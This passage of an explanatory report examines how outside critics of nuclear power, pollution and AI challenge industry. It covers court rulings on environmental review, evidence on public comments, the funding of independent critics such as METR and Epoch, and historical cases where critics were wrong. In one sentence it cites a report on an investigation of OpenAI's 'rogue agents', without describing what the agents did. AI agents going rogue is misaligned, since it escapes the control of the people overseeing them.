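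Walker calls the AEC's original policy a major blunder because it probably caused worse delays than complying from the start would have. The Army Corps of Engineers, which also promoted the projects it reviewed, had accepted the law much more willingly. By 1973, courts and lawyers cited Calvert Cliffs more than any other decision on the act (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). But the decision did not let opponents automatically halt construction. In April 1972 the same court rejected as premature a request to stop building another reactor during its environmental review (Environmental Law Reporter, *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, 1972).

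### Vermont Yankee, 1978

In April 1978 the Supreme Court restricted what judges could do for critics in two disputes over reactors. In the first, the Natural Resources Defense Council had opposed an operating licence for the Vermont Yankee plant. It wanted the AEC to count the environmental effects of reprocessing spent fuel and storing the waste. The licensing board refused, and the AEC opened a national rulemaking. It published its staff's study, took written comments and held a two-day hearing, but allowed no discovery or cross-examination. Under the final rule, each new plant's assessment would include fixed figures for these effects, which the AEC considered small.

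The D.C. Circuit threw out the rule in 1976 because it thought the procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–0. The justices said that Congress had set the required steps in 1946, and that an agency could offer more but judges could not demand it except in extremely rare cases. They reasoned that if judges could decide afterwards that a hearing should have been more like a trial, agencies would protect themselves by holding trial-like hearings on every rule. The environmental law did not change this. Judges could still ask whether the evidence supported a rule, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to do so.

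The second dispute concerned two reactors planned for Midland, Michigan. Opponents submitted 119 environmental objections but did not attend the later hearings. They later said that 17 of the objections were about saving energy instead of building the plant. The D.C. Circuit faulted the AEC for not studying energy conservation. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that critics had to explain their objections clearly enough for an agency to respond, and that hearings should not be used for "unjustified obstructionism".

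After the 1978 Vermont Yankee decision, agencies still had to consider environmental effects, as Calvert Cliffs required, but critics could no longer expect a court to give them cross-examination in a rulemaking. In the emergency cooling hearings, the AEC had agreed to allow it, and its own experts made their most damaging admissions under questioning. An agency could now take a difficult subject out of individual licensing hearings and settle it on written comments alone, with little risk of a successful challenge to the format. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) described the decision's likely effect as "widely disputed but potentially substantial".

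### Why delay is leverage, and what it costs

Delay hurts a company most after it has spent most of the money for a project. Suppose a utility has borrowed $500 million at 8% interest to build a reactor that is nearly ready. Each month of delay costs more than $3 million in interest, and the utility must get its electricity elsewhere. If opponents can credibly threaten six months of hearings, giving in may be cheaper than fighting, as utilities found with cooling towers.

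But an agency is also less willing to demand big changes to a finished plant. Roisman argued in the Calvert Cliffs case that if the AEC waited until the operating licence to consider alternatives, the money already spent would rule them out. Delay late in the process therefore helps critics who want extra equipment more than those who want a different site or no plant at all.

Critics of these rights object that they let a few people impose large costs on everyone else without making anyone safer. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, an executive at Consolidated Edison, New York City's power company, complained that the new environmental reviews would delay its almost finished Indian Point reactor and force the company to keep running older equipment that did more environmental damage. The reviews were also costly for companies, yet they left out the worst accidents, such as a core meltdown.

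The objection is fair about safety, but the environmental law was meant to make agencies consider harms such as hot water in rivers, which the AEC had refused to do without it. The lawsuits also did not start the slowdown in licensing. The average review of an application to build a reactor had already grown from about ten months in 1967 to about eighteen in 1970, when the AEC had far more applications than its staff could handle. Those figures do not cover the construction delays later in the decade, which also had other causes, so it is hard to say how much of the total delay opponents caused.

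Concern about delay has since led the federal government to narrow environmental review. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for most full impact statements and limited them to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide environmental regulations. That May the Supreme Court upheld the review of a planned 88-mile oil railway in Utah. The D.C. Circuit had faulted it for not covering the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The justices said that agencies did not have to analyse separate projects, and told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about what to study. The changes proposed for nuclear hearings in 2026 would also give intervenors less time and evidence. Shorter reviews save companies money, but they weaken critics' threat of delay and leave less time to find real faults.

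### Whether comments change rules

Many more people can afford to write a comment than to intervene or sue, but it is hard to tell whether comments influence the final rule. If the rule resembles what a company asked for, officials may have already wanted the same thing.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on whether and how public comments influence agency rules. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments. Later work with more data, by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that agencies did respond to comments and that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had more influence than others. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment.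 He suggests that agencies often discuss comments to protect themselves in court. Computer comparisons of large numbers of comments with final rules find weak links at best, and mass campaigns of near-identical letters seem to have little effect.

Comments with real information probably have more influence. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations. But the quality of commenters' evidence varies. In 2017 Natalie Hemmerich, Elizabeth Klein and Micah Berman compared the sources behind comments on tobacco rules proposed by the FDA. Opponents relied more than supporters on work that had not been peer reviewed or whose authors had a conflict of interest. That fits the tobacco companies' long history of paying for research, though it does not show that the weaker evidence changed any rule.

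### Evidence in comments on AI

Tran and her colleagues at the University of Washington asked a similar question about AI in November 2026. They searched the Federal Register and kept 40 proposed rules and requests for information, from ten agencies, that had led to some official response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. They dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with duplicates and attachments such as news articles, which left 2,664.

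They used a language model to find every source that the commenters cited, and tested the model against documents they had marked by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal materials, government documents and websites. Longer comments cite more sources, so their statistical model adjusted for how much each commenter wrote.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length | Research articles compared with business |
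|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | More than 3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | More than 5 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. About 42% of the research articles cited were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them, including universities and campaign groups as well as companies, accounted for 55% of such citations.

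One fear about AI regulation is that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. The results give some reason to think this is not happening through public comments. But a citation count is a crude measure of information. An engineer can describe how a company tests its models without citing anything, and a campaign group can cite twenty articles with the same finding. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources. They also could not test whether the evidence influenced officials, because many of the proposals had not yet produced a regulation. Companies can also lobby officials and testify to Congress, so they may not need to put their best arguments in a comment.

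### Who can afford to take part

Businesses were the largest group in the AI study, with 709 comments. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the short comments that the researchers excluded. Anyone can send a short comment, but writing one that an agency has to answer takes time and training. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that firms can send a fairly short letter and leave the legal argument to the association. A small campaign group has to make the legal argument itself.

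A hearing demands much more of critics. The opponents at Midland sent the AEC's safety advisers more than 300 written questions, and the licensing board refused to make the advisers answer. Even where a board allows such questions, critics have to read the replies, find experts and attend weeks of testimony. A handful of lawyers could win the Calvert Cliffs case because they could argue mainly from the text of a statute. Critics who dispute a computer model of a reactor accident, or a company's safety tests of an AI system, need specialists who understand the work as well as the people who did it.

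## Who paid for independent critics

American scientists usually got their income from industry or the federal government, the two parties that critics most often wanted to challenge. So critics had to find other money, and each source limited what they could do.

### Salaries, personal wealth and small gifts

Many critics lived on university salaries and did the work in their spare time. Professors could speak more freely than company scientists. Du Pont, the chemical company, warned retired staff that it could cancel their pensions for "any activity harmful to the interest of the company". But professors depended on research grants, often from federal agencies, that came up for renewal every year. During the dispute over plutonium near Denver, an Atomic Energy Commission official told two members of the Colorado committee, who worked for the Commerce Department, that he disliked one agency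 criticising another. He suggested taking the matter up with their employer and with the National Science Foundation, which funded the scientist who had measured the plutonium.

Volunteers cost almost nothing, but they had full-time jobs and rarely took up an issue before it became a crisis. By the time Ford and Kendall began asking about emergency cooling, the AEC had dozens of reactor applications to review.

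Personal wealth let some critics move faster, since a rich patron needs nobody's approval. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton hosted and paid for the first Pugwash conference, and Kendall's family had owned a textile and medical supplies company. But a patron's reputation affects the group he pays for. Eaton was friendly with Soviet leaders and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which cannot have helped Pugwash, as Western officials already considered it politically unreliable.

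Membership dues and sales spread the cost more widely. The Federation of American Scientists hired a full-time director, Jeremy Stone, in 1970, and its membership tripled in two years to about 6,000. In 1971 three scientists who had worked for Ralph Nader founded the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which studied food additives, asbestos and petrol. It spent $20,000 in its first year and had a budget of $55,000 in its second, from foundation grants and contracts. Its staff also wrote popular pamphlets, including one on nutrition that was selling 250 copies a day by 1973.

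A group with thousands of small donors doesn't rely on any one of them, but its income depends on public attention. The atomic scientists' federation was in debt within a year of its founding. Such a group also has a reason to keep its members worried.

### Foundations, governments and the courts

Foundations could pay for permanent staff. The Ford Foundation covered part of the costs of the Environmental Defense Fund and similar groups for several years. The Environmental Defense Fund began hiring young scientists in 1971 and had six by 1973. They prepared the scientific side of many of its lawsuits.

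Governments sometimes paid for research that embarrassed them. Britain's Medical Research Council supported Doll and Hill while the Treasury relied on tobacco duty. In the United States, however, the National Science Foundation refused in 1971 to support *Environment*, a magazine that campaigned on scientific issues, while it continued to fund the uncontroversial *Science News*. It later said its job was to support science in general, not its application to particular social problems, a reason officials could use to reject almost any critic.

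Lawsuits could also bring in money. Some American laws let judges order the losing side to pay the winner's lawyers, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that judges generally couldn't do so without such a law. Fee awards also come only after a victory, so a group needs other money to start a case. Settlement money can come with conditions. The 1998 tobacco settlement paid for a new anti-smoking foundation but barred it from vilifying the companies in its advertisements. Lorillard, one of the companies, accused the foundation of breaking that rule and lost in Delaware's highest court in 2006.

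### MacArthur's exit from nuclear policy

The MacArthur Foundation gave roughly $100 million to outside groups working on nuclear risks between 2015 and 2020. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a last round of about $30 million. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues, of which MacArthur provided about $15 million, or nearly a third. MacArthur estimated its own share at about 45%.

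A new funder, Longview Philanthropy, expected to give about $10 million a year, so Toma forecast a gap of only about $5 million. She still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". MacArthur had made large, multi-year grants with few restrictions, and some of its grantees had few other major donors. Toma, who had spent more than fifteen years in philanthropy, was urging other funders to step in, so she had a reason to stress the danger.

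Most of the evidence on what happened next comes from the MacArthur Foundation itself. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews with grantees, experts and other funders. Ten established organisations had shared $12.8 million to help them through the change. All ten looked for new donors and nearly half found some replacement money, but most were worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

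The evaluators concluded that the field had less money, but they gave no yearly totals, so it is hard to say how much funding fell. MacArthur ended the programme earlier than planned after a review of its strategy in late 2020, not because the danger had passed. Russia invaded Ukraine about a year after the announcement. Critics who depend on a foundation can lose their income for reasons unrelated to their work or to the risk they study.

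### Taking money from an industry

Cochrane could challenge Roche over Tamiflu without losing income because it took no drug company money. The Sierra Club, which helped win the Calvert Cliffs case, was less careful about its funding. Between 2007 and 2010 it accepted more than $25 million from the gas industry for its campaign against coal-fired power stations. Most of the money came from Aubrey McClendon, head of Chesapeake Energy, a large gas producer.

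Gas competes with coal, so the club was taking money from one industry to attack its rival. Its members did not know who was paying, and the club also had to take a position on gas drilling. A new director, Michael Brune, ended the gifts in 2010, and the club acknowledged them publicly in 2012. The gifts may not have changed its position, since many environmentalists then saw gas as a cleaner substitute for coal. But people living near gas wells had good reason to doubt that the club had judged drilling fairly.

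The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, shows how researchers can use industry money with more protection. In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed people's health. The institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* describes poor relations between the companies and the EPA at the time, and "dueling, defensive science" that did little to advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to set up the institute as a joint body, and it opened in 1980.

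The institute is a buffer between the people who pay and the people who do the research:

- The EPA provides half of its core budget, and the vehicle industry normally provides the other half. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors, counted 24 manufacturers among the funders, so no single company could cripple the institute by leaving.
- An independent board runs it, and the institute decides which questions matter most.
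- Scientists compete for its grants, and it oversees their work.
- Independent reviewers examine the results, which the institute then compares with other research and reports to both government and industry.

The arrangement faced a hard test in the late 1990s, when industry groups wanted the data behind two large American studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The researchers gave their data to the institute, which chose a separate team to reanalyse them. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. Companies that had helped to pay for the institute could not easily call the result biased, and the EPA could not easily have done so if the team had found serious errors.

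The institute's main weakness is that it needs both sides to keep paying. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, and a government that disliked air quality rules could end such grants. The institute also does less than an outside critic. It can find that exhaust is harmful, but somebody else has to sue, campaign or propose a rule.

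### A few donors for AI safety

Critics of AI depend more on one funder, Coefficient Giving, than the nuclear groups ever did on MacArthur. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers and donors, has rough estimates for the main funders.

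| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 money in the guide, which includes several smaller funders and may count some grants twice. Coefficient's 2026 figure looks too high. The technology site TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026 for all causes, with about half going to global health charities. It also pays for work on animal welfare, so it would have less than $1 billion left for AI.

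Individual groups can depend even more on one funder. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists the gifts of $70,000 or more that it receives. The gifts in Epoch AI's *Funders* total about $50 million since 2022, and Coefficient gave about $48 million of that, or 96%. Redwood Research, which took part in the Hugging Face investigation, received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025.

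Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended this kind of funding in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, that governments move more slowly, and that companies should not regulate themselves. He also noted that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff. These are good reasons for Coefficient to pay for the work, but they do not explain why one funder should provide most of the money.

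### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Several of these donors have invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, has given money to METR.

Some people therefore think of Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger told Smith that it was "definitely not", that Coefficient had no comparable personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation too. His answer may become harder to defend, because Anthropic's executives like Coefficient, according to Smith, and Anthropic's founders and staff are expected to give away enormous sums if the company goes public. Berger said he had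 no idea how much of that money Coefficient would get, because it will come from many individuals.

Many separate donors would have less control over a critic than one, but Anthropic's staff would all lose money if a critic's findings drove down the company's share price. They might also prefer some critics to others. Some opponents of the AI industry expect people who made their money in AI to fund technical researchers who work alongside the companies, but not campaigns to stop AI development. Tallinn is a partial counterexample because, although he has invested in Anthropic, his fund's priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches.

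The OpenAI Foundation has a much more direct tie, because much of its wealth, about $130 billion on paper, is a 26% stake in OpenAI. One of OpenAI's co-founders also runs the team that makes the foundation's grants on AI safety and related risks. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of nonprofits that watches the company, asks whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". A group that took the foundation's money to assess OpenAI would be in much the same position as the Sierra Club was with gas, although the public would know about the tie.

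TNW warns that money for scrutiny will rise and fall with the value of AI companies. If their shares crashed, critics would lose income just when, in TNW's view, companies needed more watching. A crash might also slow AI development, which would reduce that need. Epoch, by contrast, keeps some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio, partly because it expects them to gain value in the futures where its work matters most. Donors can also disappear for other reasons. Many AI safety groups had expected money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in November 2022.

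### Free computing and paid tests

METR takes no money from AI companies and has a wider range of funders than Epoch does. The donors METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute, traders at the financial firm Jane Street and a group of donors assembled by the organisers of the TED talks. It also earns a small amount by advising the European Union's AI Office.

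METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an earlier appeal for donations, that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation from a frontier developer's employees or made at their direction. The change protects METR from a charge of bias, but it also excludes many of the potential donors most likely to understand its work.

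METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, as it did during the Hugging Face investigation, and Barnes listed this as one of METR's conflicting incentives. METR has to use a company's models to test them, but it also uses free access for its other research and engineering, and a company that took offence could withdraw that access. Paying for the models it uses in that other work would make METR less dependent on the companies, though they would still decide whether it could test unreleased models.

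Epoch accepts paid work from AI companies. It has tested models for Google DeepMind and xAI and has done projects for OpenAI and Anthropic. Before accepting a contract, it asks whether it can publish the results and have full control over what it says. It tries to charge at least what consultants would, so that its donors do not subsidise the companies. It names these clients but does not say how much they paid, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depends on them.

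The rules do not always prevent trouble. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch later admitted it should have been more open. It now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

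Turning down company money is expensive for METR because it has to compete with AI companies for staff. Barnes wrote that hiring was the main limit on METR's work, and that rapidly rising pay at the companies made it harder. The Center for Science in the Public Interest had six full-time staff in 1973, which is very few by Redwood's standards. Member dues and volunteers' evening work sustained much of the campaign against the supersonic airliner, but they would not be enough to employ many researchers who could work at a frontier developer.

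## When outside critics were wrong or overcautious

Critics who cannot afford specialists are more likely to make mistakes, but well-informed critics made them too. Some mistakes deserve more blame than others, and the differences are easy to lose in hindsight. Three kinds are worth separating:

- False claim: a statement that contradicts evidence the critics could have known at the time.
- Reasonable warning: a warning that fits the evidence of its day, although later research does not bear it out. The alarm over heart attacks on Avandia may be one.
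- Harmful remedy: a response to a real danger that does as much damage as it prevents, or moves the damage to someone else.

One campaign can include all three, because campaigners usually make several claims and ask for several things. A reasonable warning also becomes a false claim if critics keep repeating it after the evidence has changed.

### Emergency cooling

In December 1978 LOFT (for "loss of fluid test"), the Idaho test reactor that the AEC had been so slow to build, ran its first cooling test with a nuclear core. Researchers opened fast valves to imitate a large pipe break, then measured how hot the cladding became before emergency water cooled it. LOFT produced up to 50 million watts of heat, compared with about 3,500 million in a large commercial plant, and its core was a little under half the normal length.

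| Test | Conditions | Hottest cladding |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Half power, coolant pumps running | About 960°F |
| May 1979 | Fuel rods as hot as in a commercial plant, pumps running | About 1,190°F |
| June 1982 | Similar power, pumps cut off at once | About 1,480°F |
| Legal limit | | 2,200°F |

In the first two tests the rods cooled within seconds, before any emergency water arrived. The pumps were still pushing water into the reactor vessel faster than the break let it out, and the extra water swept up through the core. Nobody had predicted this early cooling. In 1982 the researchers prevented it by stopping the pumps, and the emergency water still cooled the whole core within about 65 seconds.

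*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) concluded that the cladding stayed well below the limit throughout the large-break tests. Only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the break, whereas about 90% had escaped in the small tests of 1970 that started the dispute. One later test was also relevant to Oak Ridge's worry about swollen fuel rods. The researchers planned to hold back the emergency water until some specially enriched rods had swollen and burst, and a relatively small amount of water then cooled the core. But they injected it from above, following a German design, and only 24 of the 1,300 rods contained the special fuel.

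So the Union of Concerned Scientists' fear that the water would not reach the core looks like a reasonable warning that later tests did not confirm. The group was right that the AEC's computer programs could not predict what would happen. Leach and Linebarger found in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* that the programs overestimated the fuel temperatures and needed improvement. Ten years later, newer programs still could not calculate the early cooling well. They erred on the safe side, but the AEC could not have known that in 1971.

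The tests led the NRC to relax its rule in September 1988. It kept the temperature limit but let companies use realistic calculations, with an estimate of their uncertainty, instead of the pessimistic assumptions of 1973. In the Federal Register (1988), the agency called the old methods "highly conservative" and said that they had restricted some reactors unnecessarily and made electricity more expensive, though it gave no total for the cost. The NRC's staff had calculated that running reactors at 5% higher power would add negligible risk.

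The critics share the blame for the extra caution, but the AEC's own staff wrote the 1973 rule, and pessimistic assumptions made sense without the experiments the Union had been asking for. The Union's demand to stop licensing reactors is harder to defend. If the AEC had agreed to wait for tests of a nuclear core, it would have waited more than seven years.

The critics had also helped keep attention on large breaks, but the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the President's Commission that investigated it, pointed out in his *Supplemental Views* that engineers had already analysed and predicted accidents of this type. The critics could therefore have found out about them. In 1988 the NRC wrote that a large break was so improbable that the choice between the old and new calculations made little difference to public risk.

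### Reactors and coal

The wider charge against opponents of nuclear power is that they saved people from a small danger and left them with a larger one. Power companies that did not build reactors mostly burned other fuels instead, often coal, whose smoke contains fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated from European data that coal caused about 25 deaths from air pollution for every terawatt-hour of electricity (a billion kilowatt-hours), gas about 3, and nuclear power less than 0.1.

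A billion-watt reactor running 60% of the time, as many did in the 1970s, makes about 5.3 terawatt-hours a year. At the European rate, a coal plant making the same electricity would cause about 130 deaths a year. The number for a particular plant depends on how clean it is and how many people live downwind.

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists who favour nuclear power, estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, with a range of about 400,000 to 7 million. By comparison, a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that the 1986 Chernobyl accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Other estimates, which include people who received small doses, are several times higher.

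These figures measure what reactors saved, not how many more would have run without the critics. American electricity use grew about 7% a year until 1973 and less than half as fast afterward. Utilities had ordered plants to meet demand that never came, and high interest rates made long projects very expensive. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Stricter safety rules, which critics had pressed for, probably accounted for some of that. But even without opposition, utilities would have struggled to finish most of the cancelled plants or sell their electricity.

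Critics had a clearer effect on plants that were already complete. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open the finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and the country later built a coal-fired plant nearby. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 after decades of protest and a government decision that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the early closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from burning more coal, a harm that counts against the closures whatever the true risk of the reactors.

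John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin's claim that permitted radiation could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year was closer to false. The limit applied to someone standing at a plant's fence all year, so the whole country could not have received that dose. According to Walker and Wellock, most plants in 1968 released less than 3% of the radioactivity permitted in water and less than 1% of that permitted as gas. The best defence of Gofman and Tamplin is that they were criticising the limit, not actual releases. If plants needed only a few percent of what the AEC allowed, the limit was needlessly loose. In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100.

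The Union never called for all reactors to close permanently, and its position shifted as concern about climate change grew. In 2018 it reported that more than a third of American nuclear plants were unprofitable or due to close, and that shutting the unprofitable ones early could raise the power industry's carbon emissions by up to 6% by 2035. It supported a price on carbon and temporary aid for plants with good safety records. It continued to criticise the NRC and question the safety of new reactor designs. The Union could not have made the comparison with coal nearly as well in the 1970s, because the strongest studies of fine particles came out only in the 1990s.

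### Supersonic airliners and the ozone layer

Opponents of the supersonic airliner argued mainly about noise and money, but some warned that its exhaust would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In May 1970 Russell Train, President Nixon's chief environmental adviser, told Congress that 500 aircraft could increase the water vapour in that part of the atmosphere by 50 to 100% over several years, which would destroy some ozone. In March 1971 the physicist James McDonald testified that the loss of ozone could cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year.

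That August, five months after Congress had ended the programme, the chemist Harold Johnston argued that people had been worrying about the wrong gas. He pointed instead to nitrogen oxides, which form in hot engines and can destroy ozone repeatedly. He calculated that a fleet of supersonic airliners could cut the ozone layer by about half.

The estimates then changed repeatedly. By 1975 government and academic reviewers expected several hundred large aircraft to remove roughly 10 to 20% of the ozone over the northern hemisphere. In 1977 chemists measured a reaction that helps form ozone and found it many times faster than they had assumed. By about 1979 some computer models predicted that the aircraft would slightly increase ozone. Further measurements in the early 1980s changed the forecast back to a loss.

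The warning about water vapour was therefore reasonable but largely wrong about the cause, and Johnston's first figure was far too high. In *The Supersonic Transport* (1974), Primack and von Hippel wrote cautiously that nitrogen oxides might be much more serious than people had thought and water vapour perhaps less important, and that better models would have to settle the question.

The airliner's supporters had been much more certain. William Magruder, who ran the programme, told senators in 1970 that there was no evidence the airliner was likely to have significant adverse effects on the atmosphere. Senator Barry Goldwater accused the critics of using the "big lie" technique. He relied on a Library of Congress report, and Primack and von Hippel found that its author had apparently invented several of the far-fetched arguments he attributed to the critics.

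The mistake probably did little harm, since Congress had cancelled the American aircraft mainly for other reasons and only 14 Concordes ever carried paying passengers. It also prompted useful research. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who had checked their calculation with Johnston, showed that chlorine from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone in a similar way. Their warning was correct, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible.

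### DDT and malaria

Some writers have accused Rachel Carson and the Environmental Defense Fund of causing millions of deaths from malaria. The 1972 American ban on DDT could not have directly caused those deaths, because it did not cover exports or use against disease.

The dates do not fit either. The World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, relying mainly on DDT sprayed on the inside walls of houses, and gave up the goal in 1969. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, cut its cases from about 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, then stopped spraying because the disease seemed beaten. In 1969 it had more than 500,000 cases. It went back to DDT, but mosquitoes became resistant, and in 1977 it switched to another insecticide. India made DDT and used it throughout, but its recorded cases rose from about 100,000 in 1965 to more than 6 million in 1976. Money for health workers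 had run short, and resistance had spread there too.

Spraying crops also exposed mosquitoes to DDT and helped them become resistant. Carson had warned about resistance in *Silent Spring*. Restricting DDT on farms may therefore have kept it useful for longer against malaria.

The accusation is stronger for the 1990s. Some environmental groups wanted governments to phase out DDT everywhere, and aid agencies were reluctant to pay for DDT. South Africa replaced it in 1996 with pyrethroids, another class of insecticide. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids returned, and reported cases rose from about 9,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. Heavy rain and a failing malaria drug also contributed. After the country brought back DDT and introduced a better drug, cases fell steeply.

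Replacing DDT there did harm, though no one can say how many deaths the same pressure caused elsewhere. Public health scientists protested in time to influence the Stockholm Convention, the 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, which allows countries to use DDT against disease. By 2006, when the WHO again recommended spraying it indoors, the Environmental Defense Fund also supported that use.

### Silicone breast implants

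American surgeons began using silicone breast implants in the early 1960s, before the FDA had the power to approve medical devices. Congress gave it that power in 1976, but for years the agency did not ask manufacturers to prove implants were safe. By the early 1990s, between one and two million American women had them.

Public Citizen's Health Research Group, which Sidney Wolfe and Ralph Nader founded, campaigned against silicone breast implants from the late 1980s. It warned about cancer, leaks and hardening of the breast. Some women and doctors also blamed the implants for autoimmune diseases such as lupus, and a national television programme presented their stories in December 1990. A year later a jury awarded one woman $7.3 million from Dow Corning, the best-known manufacturer. In April 1992 the FDA restricted the implants to women having breast reconstruction and to clinical trials.

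The FDA's head, David Kessler, said that the companies had failed to provide the proof of safety that the law required, but he did not say that implants caused disease. Dow Corning's own papers showed that some of its staff had worried for years about leaking gel and thin testing. Up to this point, the critics' warning was reasonable.

The evidence soon went against the claim about immune diseases. In June 1994 Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 similar women who did not. The risk of these and related diseases was 1.06 times as high with implants, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.97, so the study could not rule out a large increase in rare diseases. Bigger studies narrowed the range. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, found no convincing evidence that implants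 caused diseases elsewhere in the body. By then, lawyers who still told juries that the link was established were making a false claim.

The same committee agreed with the critics that implants often ruptured, hardened and led to more surgery. In November 2006 the FDA let two companies sell them again for cosmetic surgery, on condition that the companies follow about 40,000 women for ten years. Regulators later linked rough-surfaced implants to a rare cancer of the immune system, and one of the two companies withdrew its own in 2019. The critics had not predicted that cancer, but they had asked for the long-term studies that help find such risks.

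### Who pays for a mistaken warning

Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995, although implants had been a very small part of its business, and came out in 2004 after agreeing to pay women more than $2 billion. Other patients were affected too, because companies that supplied materials for devices such as heart valves and artificial joints became afraid of being sued, and some stopped selling to device makers. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect the suppliers. Many women spent years fearing a disease that their implants had not caused, and some had the implants surgically removed.

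Public Citizen paid nothing, because it sold no product that a court could find defective, and American law protects people who speak on public questions unless they lie or are reckless about the truth. The decision was also Kessler's, not Public Citizen's. A scientist who is wrong may lose standing with colleagues, but a campaign group's supporters may not notice its mistakes, or may remember its successes instead. People harmed by an unnecessary warning often don't know it. People who died from coal smoke, for example, could not have known that a reactor would have saved them, so nobody sued the reactor's opponents.

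Companies that ignored correct warnings also often faced few consequences for a long time, and they did far more harm than mistaken critics did. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since the first official report in 1964. Many of them would have smoked whatever the government did, but the tobacco companies spent much of that time denying the evidence. Merck kept selling Vioxx for three years after the Cleveland cardiologists asked for a proper trial.

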